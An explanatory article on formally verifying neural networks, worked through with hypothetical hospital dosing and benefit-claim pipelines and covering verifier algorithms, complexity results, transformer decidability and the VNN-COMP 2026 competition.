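# Formal verification of neural networks in medical and legal decisions: what can be proved and with which tools

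## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a defined set. Testing checks only the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof covers the whole set. The methods come from software engineering, where people have proved facts about programs since the 1940s, and one of their first uses on neural networks was in aircraft collision avoidance. Their use in medicine and law is newer. Hospitals already use large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, to summarise patient records. Researchers have built networks that propose drug doses and systems that apply legal rules to the facts of a case. How much anyone can prove about such a system depends on what the network computes and whether the desired behaviour can be stated exactly.

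### What a network computes

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from a network with one input and one output, which doubles the input, adds 1, and replaces a negative result with zero:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The last step, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Larger networks repeat this pattern in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU or a similar function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has the network can evaluate it on any input.

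A neural network takes numbers as input, so a greyscale image is represented as a list of pixel brightnesses and a sentence as a vector called its embedding. A classifier produces one number per class, and its answer is the class with the largest number. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, even though the network is a fixed function.

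### Properties and counterexamples

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stopped and always produced the factorial of its input. Albarghouthi calls this functional correctness, meaning that the program implements a mathematical function that somebody has written down. He considers it an unrealistic goal for deep learning because nobody can write down the function. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of correct translation from English into Hindi, which is why people train a network to translate instead of programming it. Researchers can still prove narrower properties of the network.

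A property, or specification, is one such narrower thing. Most of the properties that matter here have the form

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. Take the small network above, let X be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let Y be the numbers from 0 to 2.9. The property fails, since f(1) = 3. An input inside X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and here every x above 0.95 is one. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 sees no output above 2.8 and finds nothing wrong. Ten inputs drawn at random from X would miss the faulty region about 60% of the time. If Y reaches up to 3 instead, the property holds, and the proof takes a line: f never falls as x grows, so its largest value on X is f(1) = 3. Networks with thousands of units allow no such one-line argument. The search for a proof or a counterexample then falls to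 a program, a verifier.

That search can also be described as looking for the worst input, as in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023). Each output gets a score that is zero or more exactly when the output lies in Y. The property holds if and only if the lowest score over all inputs in X is zero or more.

The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the decision. For example, suppose c is a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. X contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of c by at most 0.1, and Y contains the outputs that give the same digit the network gives for c. X is infinite, so testing cannot cover every image in it. Robustness does not guarantee correctness. If the network misclassifies c, a proof of robustness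 establishes that it misclassifies every image in X in the same way.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A program that always answered "unknown" would therefore be sound but useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. These definitions are close to those in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) instead counts a verifier as complete if it recognises every true property. By that definition, a program that answered "proved" to every question would be complete, though unsound.

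For a hospital or a court, an unsound verifier is worse than an incomplete one because it can supply a proof of a property that the network does not have. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" about a property that holds, which wastes the user's time.

Outsiders can check a counterexample much more easily than a proof, because they only need to run the network on that input. The field's annual competition uses this check to settle disagreements between tools. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it. The organisers run its counterexample through a reference copy of the network and check the output. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside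 X, to allow for rounding. They stopped in 2026 because, with that tolerance, one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a violation of the loosened one.

There is no quick way to check a reported proof. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes cases where a single verifier reports success and no other tool finds a counterexample, so outsiders can't easily tell a hard proof from a bug. A proof may also fail for the deployed network, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers. This problem is the main subject of *No Soundness in the Real World*.

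### Three kinds of guarantee

A proof over all of X is the strongest guarantee, but for many systems nobody can obtain one. People often use two weaker guarantees instead, and do not always distinguish them when discussing "verified" AI.

| | Ranges over | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | the inputs tried | the outputs for those inputs lie in Y |
| Worst-case proof | every input in a set X | f(x) lies in Y for all x in X |
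| Sampling bound | a probability distribution | the chance of failure is at most ε, at a stated confidence |
| Answer check | one output | this output agrees with the formal rules and the facts supplied |

A worst-case proof covers every input in X, including rare inputs, inputs an adversary might choose, and inputs no patient or claimant has yet produced. It involves no probabilities, and it gives no information about inputs outside X, even those just outside it.

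A sampling bound suits systems that are too large for such a proof, or random by design. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out the basic version. They fix one prompt and let the language model answer it n times, independently. An oracle, which may be a word list, another network or a human reader, labels each answer harmful or harmless. A classical statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then turns the count of harmful answers into limits on the true probability of harm. If none of the n answers was harmful, the upper limit is

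1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

at confidence 1 − α. For 99% confidence and 1,000 harmless answers this comes to about 0.53%, and for 10,000 harmless answers to about 0.053%. It never reaches zero. The remaining 1% of doubt concerns bad luck in the draw: if one repeated the whole exercise many times, the limits would miss the true probability in at most one run out of a hundred.

A statistical bound applies only to the distribution that was sampled. Nazeri and colleagues bound the model's own randomness on a single prompt, so each new prompt needs a new sample. Other researchers also draw the prompts at random, and their bounds would apply to the population the prompts came from. Such a bound may not hold for patients on another ward who write differently. The oracle's mistakes also enter the count undetected, so a bound of 0.5% on "answers that the oracle labels harmful" is a bound on harm only to the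 extent that the oracle labels harm correctly.

An answer check examines a network's output, not the network itself. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes such a check for decisions on public benefits. A language model translates clauses of a statute into logical constraints, and a solver determines whether those constraints, the facts of the case and the explanation given to the claimant can all be true together. Suppose a letter refuses a benefit because the household's income exceeds the limit, but the recorded income is below it. The constraints contradict one another, so the letter fails the check. Since the solver doesn't analyze the network, the network's size makes no difference. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) use "warrant" to mean a record, separate from the verdict,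 that a third party can check independently. An answer check can supply a warrant for one verdict, but each further verdict needs its own.

### A medical example: the dose

Real decisions pass through several components and people, which together form a decision pipeline. For example, an imaginary ward treats severe infections with vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fails to cure at low ones. A small classifier, the message filter, decides whether a patient's message reports a symptom or asks for medical advice. If so, the message goes to the clinical team, and otherwise to the front desk. A large language model, the summariser, condenses the patient's record to a page. A dosing network proposes the next dose. A clinician reads the message and the summary, then approves or changes the proposed dose.

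Each part resembles a system in a published study. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that recognise what a user is asking, and requests for medical advice are among its motivating cases. Its proofs cover infinite regions of embeddings, although few points in such a region may correspond to a sentence anyone could write, a problem known as the embedding gap. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a summariser inside a hospital's record system. For *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) built and verified a vancomycin dosing network trained on simulated patients.

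The critical path is the part of a pipeline where an error can reach the patient. Here it includes the summariser, the dosing network and the clinician. The filter is on it only because it could send a medical message, such as a report of a spreading rash, to the front desk, and the patient may then come to harm. If it sends a question about parking to the clinician, the clinician loses a minute.

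For the dosing network, the most important property has an exact statement. The network of Sirman and colleagues takes five numbers: the current drug concentration c, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Let C_safe be the highest safe concentration, and let κ be the greatest rise in concentration that one unit of drug causes, computed beforehand from a model of how the body absorbs and clears it. The property is

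c + κ · dose(c, temperature, white cells, age, weight) ≤ C_safe

for every c from 0 to C_safe, every temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, every white cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, every age from 18 to 89 and every weight from 50 to 100 kg. If the limit is 20 units and the patient stands at 15, the proposed dose may add at most 5 at its peak. A patient who weighs 105 kg lies outside X, and the proof does not apply to her. Nor does the property amount to good treatment. A network that proposed next to nothing for everybody would satisfy it and leave the infections to run their course, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their own network treats patients.

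Ideally, the summariser would omit nothing that matters. This property can be written in a similar form: for every record, and every sentence s in that record, if s matters then the summary covers s. But neither "matters" nor "covers" has a definition that a verifier could use. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) replaces "matters" with an estimate of the probability that a clinician would have included the sentence's content, learned from the summaries that clinicians wrote for past hospital admissions. Two clinicians then judged 250 candidate omissions from 25 machine-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of these as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 71. Clinicians also sometimes disagreed about coverage. When two clinicians labelled 300 sentences as directly stated in a summary, indirectly reflected in it or absent, they chose the same label 81% of the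 time.

Invented statements are easier to define than omissions, since a reader can check each one against the record. Omissions also seem to be more common. In the trial by Kahl and colleagues, the physicians' comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. The tool ran on a GPT-4 version from March 2023 and could process very little text at once, so these counts are weak evidence about current models. But even with a better model, omissions would be hard to define because, as Kahl and colleagues point out, emergency physicians and family doctors want different things from the same record.

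### A legal example: the benefit claim

Another example is an imaginary office that decides on income support. A fact extractor, again a large language model, reads the case file and fills in a form with the claimant's monthly income, household size and disability. A rule engine, which is ordinary software, applies the statute to the form. A small network produces a risk score, which estimates how likely the claimant is to have misreported something. An official sees all three results and decides.

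*Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a real system with a similar core. The system combines a language model with rules to assess a type of claim in Dutch insolvency law that lets creditors undo a debtor's harmful transactions. The evaluation compared the system's true-or-false findings and final verdicts with hand annotations of ten judgments.

In the benefits office, the critical path runs from the extractor through the rule engine to the official, and it includes the risk score if the official gives the score any weight. Suppose the income limit is 1,200 a month, and the file shows a monthly wage of 1,100 and a one-time bonus of 300. The extractor wrongly adds the two and enters 1,400 on the form as monthly income. The rule engine correctly applies the limit to that figure and refuses the claim. An answer check that takes its facts from the form finds no error in the refusal letter.

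Parts of this pipeline also have properties that can be stated exactly. We can require that the rule engine grGrant support exactly when income is below the statutory limit, for every income and household size, or that two claimants who differ only in nationality receive the same risk score. The extractor should fill the form with the facts that the file establishes, but there is no formal definition of what a file establishes. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, observe that evidence concerns the truth of everyday events, and that when evidence is insufficient, a court applies rules on the burden of proof, which are often complex and sometimes unwritten. They also count open terms such as "reasonableness" among the hard cases. A verifier may answer "unknown" in such cases, but they note that a judge has to decide.

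## How verifiers prove a property, and what theory says about the cost

The dose limit in the hospital example and the equal-score rule in the benefits office are exact statements, so a program can try to prove them. A network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants between its ReLUs, and fast algorithms exist for reasoning about such linear steps. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. A ReLU is undecided over a set of inputs if it is active for some of them and inactive for others. The amount of computation a proof needs depends largely on how many ReLUs are undecided.

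A network with two ReLUs is large enough to show how each method works. Let a and b lie between −1 and 1, and let

u = a + b
v = a − b
y = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v)

The property is that y never exceeds 2.5. It holds because y's maximum is 2 (reached, for instance, at a = 1, b = 0), but a verifier has to prove it for infinitely many pairs of a and b.

### Turning the network into constraints

One way to settle the question is to search for a counterexample directly. The verifier collects every condition that a counterexample must meet:

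−1 ≤ a ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ b ≤ 1
u = a + b and v = a − b
p = ReLU(u) and q = ReLU(v)
p + q > 2.5

If no a and b meet all of these, the property holds. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, so it can answer this question. Before 2020, every tool had its own way of writing properties down, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Most tools now share a format called VNN-LIB, which borrows its syntax from SMT solvers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a property file describes the counterexamples, so the answer "unsatisfiable" amounts to a proof.

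All the conditions above are linear except the two ReLUs. Each ReLU has two cases, either u ≥ 0 and p = u, or u < 0 and p = 0. A general-purpose solver tries these cases, and n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that this explosion also happens in practice, and that the specialised tools of the time could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts from values that may violate some of the constraints, so p may temporarily differ from ReLU(u), and repairs the violations one at a time. It only occasionally has to split a ReLU into its two cases.

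The solver Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a solver that went through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex still proved several properties, for example that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

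Mixed-integer programming replaces the either-or with a switch d that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write the encoding out. For p = ReLU(u), with u between −2 and 2 and a helper variable s, it is

u = p − s, p ≥ 0, s ≥ 0
p ≤ 2(1 − d), s ≤ 2d

If d = 0, then s must be 0 and p equals u, so the ReLU is active. If d = 1, then p must be 0. The 2s in the second line come from the bounds on u, which have to be computed before the solver can start. Sälzer and Lange point out that such bounds are only guaranteed to exist if the property limits every input. α,β-CROWN, which usually wins the annual competition, uses this encoding for smaller networks, after a first pass that makes the bounds as tight as possible.

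If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes linear and much easier to solve, but its solutions may no longer correspond to anything the network can do. Adding the last two inequalities removes d and leaves p ≤ (u + 2)/2. This is a linear relaxation of the ReLU, and verifiers can use it without a solver.

### Computing bounds layer by layer

Bound propagation computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. In its simplest form, it tracks an interval for each value in the network. Here u and v both lie in [−2, 2], so ReLU(u) and ReLU(v) both lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, since 4 is more than 2.5. This method ignores that u and v depend on the same b, so they can't both be 2: u reaches 2 only when b = 1, and v only when b = −1. But it takes very little computation, which *Floating-Point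 Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives as the reason interval analysis can handle large networks.

Linear relaxation keeps a formula for each value instead of just two numbers. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. For a ReLU whose input ranges from L < 0 to U > 0, the line is U(z − L)/(U − L). Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

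y ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 + (a − b + 2)/2 = a + 2 ≤ 3

Since the verifier kept the formulas, b cancels and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still too high.

The CROWN family of verifiers does this for whole networks. They bound every undecided ReLU with one line above and one below, then work back from the output until the formula contains only the network's inputs. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and newer versions tune these slopes to tighten the final bound. Tuning wouldn't help in the example, because an upper bound on y uses only the upper lines. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

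Other tools track the shape of a layer's reachable set, the set of values it can produce. In the example, the possible pairs (u, v) form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Intervals enclose it in a square with twice its area. The diamond is a zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments. Its segments are one for a, in direction (1, 1), and one for b, in direction (1, −1). A linear step turns a zonotope into another zonotope, but a ReLU may not, so the tool has to enclose the result in a larger zonotope. It can write ReLU(u) as u/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. Doing the same for v gives y ≤ 3 again. CORA and PyRAT, two tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, use zonotopes.

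A star set is a zonotope whose coefficients must also satisfy some linear constraints, so it can represent one piece of a shape after a cut. The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets and can compute reachable sets exactly. In the example, they would cut the diamond along u = 0 and v = 0 into four triangles and apply the ReLUs to each. The results together fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where p + q is at most 2. If a property fails, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of counterexamples. For a dosing network, this set would describe every patient for whom the dose is too high, which is more useful to a hospital than a single bad case. However, each cut can double the number of pieces.

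### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with case splits. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard algorithm in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier keeps a queue of cases, starting with the original problem. It takes a case from the queue and computes a score, which is a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. If the score is positive, it has proved that case. If not, it picks an undecided ReLU and adds two copies of the case to the queue, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. If the queue becomes empty, the property holds. If the score is still negative after the verifier has fixed every ReLU in a case, the property is false, because the score no longer involves any approximation.

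In the example the margin is 2.5 − y, and the run goes as follows:

| Case | Bound on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs | a + 2 ≤ 3 | split on u |
| u < 0 | (a − b + 2)/2 ≤ 2 | proved |
| u ≥ 0 | (a + b) + (a − b + 2)/2 ≤ 3 | split on v |
| u ≥ 0, v < 0 | a + b ≤ 2 | proved |
| u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 | 2a ≤ 2 | proved |

The case split proves a property that neither intervals nor the linear relaxation could. It needed three final cases instead of four, because for u < 0 the bound was tight enough to prove the property without splitting on v.

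With more ReLUs, the method is usable only if such early stops save enough work. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 10 can produce up to 1,024 cases and 20 can produce more than a million. Ren and colleagues recorded the trees of cases that α,β-CROWN builds for five image classifiers and list sizes from 163 to 2,535 nodes. A full tree over only 20 ReLUs would have about two million nodes.

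The verifier can split the set of inputs instead of the ReLUs, for instance by treating a < 0 and a ≥ 0 separately. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers, which are programs that solve purely logical problems. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the conflict to avoid exploring that combination again.

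Researchers have recently tried mostly to reduce the number of cases a verifier visits. Ren and colleagues found that the score fell from a case to its subcases in fewer than 4% of steps on every network they examined. Their tool therefore splits several ReLUs at once, then searches back for the point at which the proof first succeeds. Over 500 problems, this cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

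When a bound is too loose to prove the property, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, use it to discard inputs that cannot violate the property. At the root of the example, the verifier found that y ≤ a + 2, so y can exceed 2.5 only if a > 0.5, and the verifier can discard all other inputs. On the remaining inputs, u and v range from −0.5 to 2, the line above each ReLU drops to 0.8z + 0.4, and the sum becomes y ≤ 1.6a + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This proves the property without any splits. On one benchmark the method removed up to 96% of the subproblems. Zhou and colleagues still describe exponential growth in the number of subproblems as the bottleneck of branch and bound, and methods like theirs delay that growth but do not eliminate it.

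### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the training examples themselves. Training for verifiability instead computes output bounds over a small region around each example and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. The bounds are often computed with intervals, though CORA uses zonotopes. The weights then tend towards values that leave few ReLUs undecided. In an extreme case, if training added 2 to both u and v in the example, both ReLUs would always be active, y would equal 2a + 4, and the linear bounds would be exact. But the network could then compute only a straight line on this set, and would fit curved data badly. Real training is less extreme, but it also trades accuracy for provability. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of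 Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, judged that progress with intervals had stagnated despite substantial effort. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, summarise earlier experiments with a related technique, which limits how fast the output may change anywhere. They conclude that it sacrifices accuracy for guarantees over very small regions, and that it prevents language models from focusing sharply on particular words. In a dosing network, lower accuracy would mean worse treatment, even if every dose stayed within the safe limit.

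### Why no known method is fast for every network

Katz and colleagues claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where the question is whether a network has a counterexample to a property made up of linear inequalities. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "yes". NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP, and nobody has found one.

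Sälzer and Lange believed the claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. To show that the question belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and the argument didn't rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU. Once the states are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so a linear program can quickly find a counterexample if there is one. Therefore, if any counterexample exists, one of manageable length does too. The same method also makes the problem easy for networks with a small, fixed number of ReLUs.

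The other half shows how to disguise a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up its clauses. With m clauses, the sum reaches m exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast puzzle solver. One thing is missing, as inputs can also be numbers such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues had added a component that was supposed to admit only values near 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it admits everything in between as well. Their replacement, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, is zero only at 0 and 1.

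They then showed that the problem is hard even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes the problem as at least as hard when the network uses smooth functions such as the sigmoid instead of ReLU, with its exact difficulty still open.

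These results also help explain why outsiders can check a counterexample much more easily than a proof. When the question is whether some input violates the property, a counterexample is short evidence that the answer is "yes". A proof of the property has to establish that the answer is "no", and most computer scientists expect that some "no" answers to NP-complete questions have no short evidence.

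The networks in these constructions have one input for every variable of the puzzle, whereas the vancomycin network has five inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied whether verification is easy when a network has few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where it is linear, and a verifier can check them one by one. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, the number of regions grows at most like n^(hd). For five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, this bound is about 300 million, and a second hidden layer raises it to about 10¹⁷. If d and h are fixed, the bound is polynomial in n, but with a large exponent. Froese and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time (the Exponential Time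 Hypothesis). With enough layers, verification can be hard even for a network with a single input. Approximating the network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers often do well in practice, as Katz and colleagues pointed out. On the aircraft networks, their solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, and it finished problems that would require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases in the worst case. A hardness theorem concerns the worst networks of a given kind, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode puzzles, so training is unlikely to produce them. Sälzer and Lange stress that networks in practical use easily meet the conditions of their theorems. A dosing network therefore belongs to a class that contains hard cases, but this doesn't show that it is hard to verify itself. The theorems rule out a verifier that is sound, complete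 and always fast, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Only experiment can show whether a verifier can settle a particular network in an hour.

### What bounds alone cannot prove

A verifier that never splits is fast, so it must fail on some true properties. How serious this is depends on the kind of bound it uses. Mirman and colleagues proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove some true property of those points. They also proved that for any radius below 1, however small, there is a set of points spaced 2 apart such that interval analysis cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network robust at that radius around all of them. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* shows, more hopefully, that networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real computers do, can approximate other functions and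 still be provably robust. But training will not necessarily find such a network.

The linear relaxation of a single ReLU can also give loose bounds. For x and y between 0 and 1, the larger of the two can be written as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). The relaxation gives an upper bound of y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although max(x, y) never exceeds 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computing this function has exact bounds, even with the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately as a function of its own input. Among functions of a single variable, these relaxations are exact for a wider class than intervals are.

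In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that relaxations of this type can give on image classifiers. These bounds hardly narrowed the gap between the properties that existing verifiers could prove and those that an attack could refute, so the existing tools were already achieving most of what such relaxations allow. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) then introduced a stronger relaxation, still for one neuron at a time, and a fast algorithm based on it outperformed the best possible method using the earlier type.

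Verifiers can also relax several ReLUs together. In the running example, the diamond implies that p + q ≤ 2, and a relaxation that covers both ReLUs can include this inequality and prove the property without a split. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that such relaxations are also incomplete for ReLU networks in general, even if they treat all the neurons in each layer together in the best possible way. The same holds for networks with sigmoid or tanh units. Verifiers may therefore still need to split, though less than with single-neuron relaxations. Rewriting the network in an equivalent form can make multi-neuron relaxations complete, but not single-neuron ones.

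### Transformers

The summariser and the fact extractor are transformers, the type of network behind almost all large language models. A transformer contains ReLU-like units and attention. For each token, attention computes a score for the other tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and takes the weighted average of those tokens' vectors. Verifiers can bound this step too. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bounds obtainable from intervals on the scores alone.

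Theorists study the simpler question of whether any string of tokens makes a given transformer output "yes". If "yes" stands for a forbidden output, such a string is a counterexample. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that this question is undecidable for one idealised class of transformers, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. These transformers read strings of any length, encode positions with unlimited precision, and use hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The question is still undecidable if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

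Real models have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits per number, and either restriction makes the question decidable. If strings can have at most n tokens, the question is NP-complete when n is written as n marks. It is NEXPTIME-complete when n is written in ordinary digits, since seven digits are enough to allow strings of a million tokens. For problems in NEXPTIME, even the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is also NEXPTIME-hard with a fixed number of bits and no limit on length. This is a stronger result than NP-completeness because it rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

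Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied another idealisation, in which each token attends to exactly one other token. Here the question is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings. On standard assumptions, any algorithm needs doubly exponential time. The proof uses a transformer whose size is polynomial in N but which can count to 2 to the power 2^N, a number with 309 digits when N = 10. The shortest string it accepts can have about that many tokens. A counterexample can therefore be too long to write down, whereas one for a ReLU network always has a manageable length. They argue that their conclusions carry over to fixed-precision arithmetic, the setting closest to real hardware. However, they assume strings of unlimited length, and a model with a context window of a few thousand tokens cannot read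 a string of 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

The length limit makes the search finite but still infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues note that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input. A verifier with access to the weights has more information to use, and it may also give up completeness. Sälzer and colleagues state that their impossibility result does not exclude incomplete methods, and the transformer verifiers they survey are all incomplete. The argument based on SAT solvers therefore has some force here too, but less than for small ReLU networks, because there is no record of complete verifiers succeeding on large transformers.

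### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a simpler model, a weighted automaton, and verifying that instead. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a string. Each move has a numerical weight. The automaton's value for a string is calculated by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding up the products. Algorithms for comparing, simplifying and checking automata have existed for decades.

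The translation has two steps. Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running total of the weights and a running average of the vectors. They then build a table with a row for every beginning of a string and a column for every ending, and fill each cell with the network's output for the combined string. If the table has a simple enough structure (low rank, in matrix terms), a standard technique recovers an automaton that agrees with the network on all strings up to a chosen length. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation, with an error that depends on how far the table is from low rank.

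The theorem covers a transformer with one attention layer and a single number as output, not the stacks of layers in real models. The recurrent network also uses the last token's query vector from the start, so that token must be available before the network processes the first one. The printed formula for the network's output contains a small mistake, because it divides the running average by the total weight a second time. For two tokens with scores of 0 and values of 2 and 4, the running average is correctly 3, but the formula returns 1.5. Removing the extra division fixes this.

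The size of the table is a more serious obstacle. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings of at most two tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Raising the length limit by one token multiplies both numbers by about 50,000. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

They also offer a statistical test that uses only samples of a model's output to check whether its distribution over strings is close to that of a known automaton. If it is, one can study the automaton instead of the model. According to their theorem, the test accepts every distance below a threshold ε and rejects every distance above it, but no finite number of samples can achieve this for distances very close to ε. The procedure they build on guarantees only that it can distinguish distances below ε/3 from distances above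 ε. Even with the theorem corrected to match, the number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the strings, and the result holds only with a stated confidence. Applying the test to a language model that summarises patient records would also require an automaton that describes good summaries, which nobody has written.

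## What the tools prove on shared benchmarks, and how often they are wrong

Theory doesn't determine how long a verifier needs for a particular network, but researchers measure this every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In the seventh edition, which ended in July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first out of 13 tools, as it had in 2025. The newcomer Vibecheck came second, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues report that two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a large language model. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned linear bounds with its own branch-and-bound solver.

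SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, finished ninth. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without case splits, and otherwise returns "unknown". It finished ahead of four tools, including nnenum, though it had the advantage of entering every benchmark while nnenum entered 12.

### How the competition works

The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of about equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with or without a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a graphics processor. The organisers call each task an instance and a set of related instances a benchmark. The time limit for an instance ranges from 20 seconds to about an hour, and the limits within a benchmark should total at most six hours. Tools earn no extra credit for finishing before the limit.

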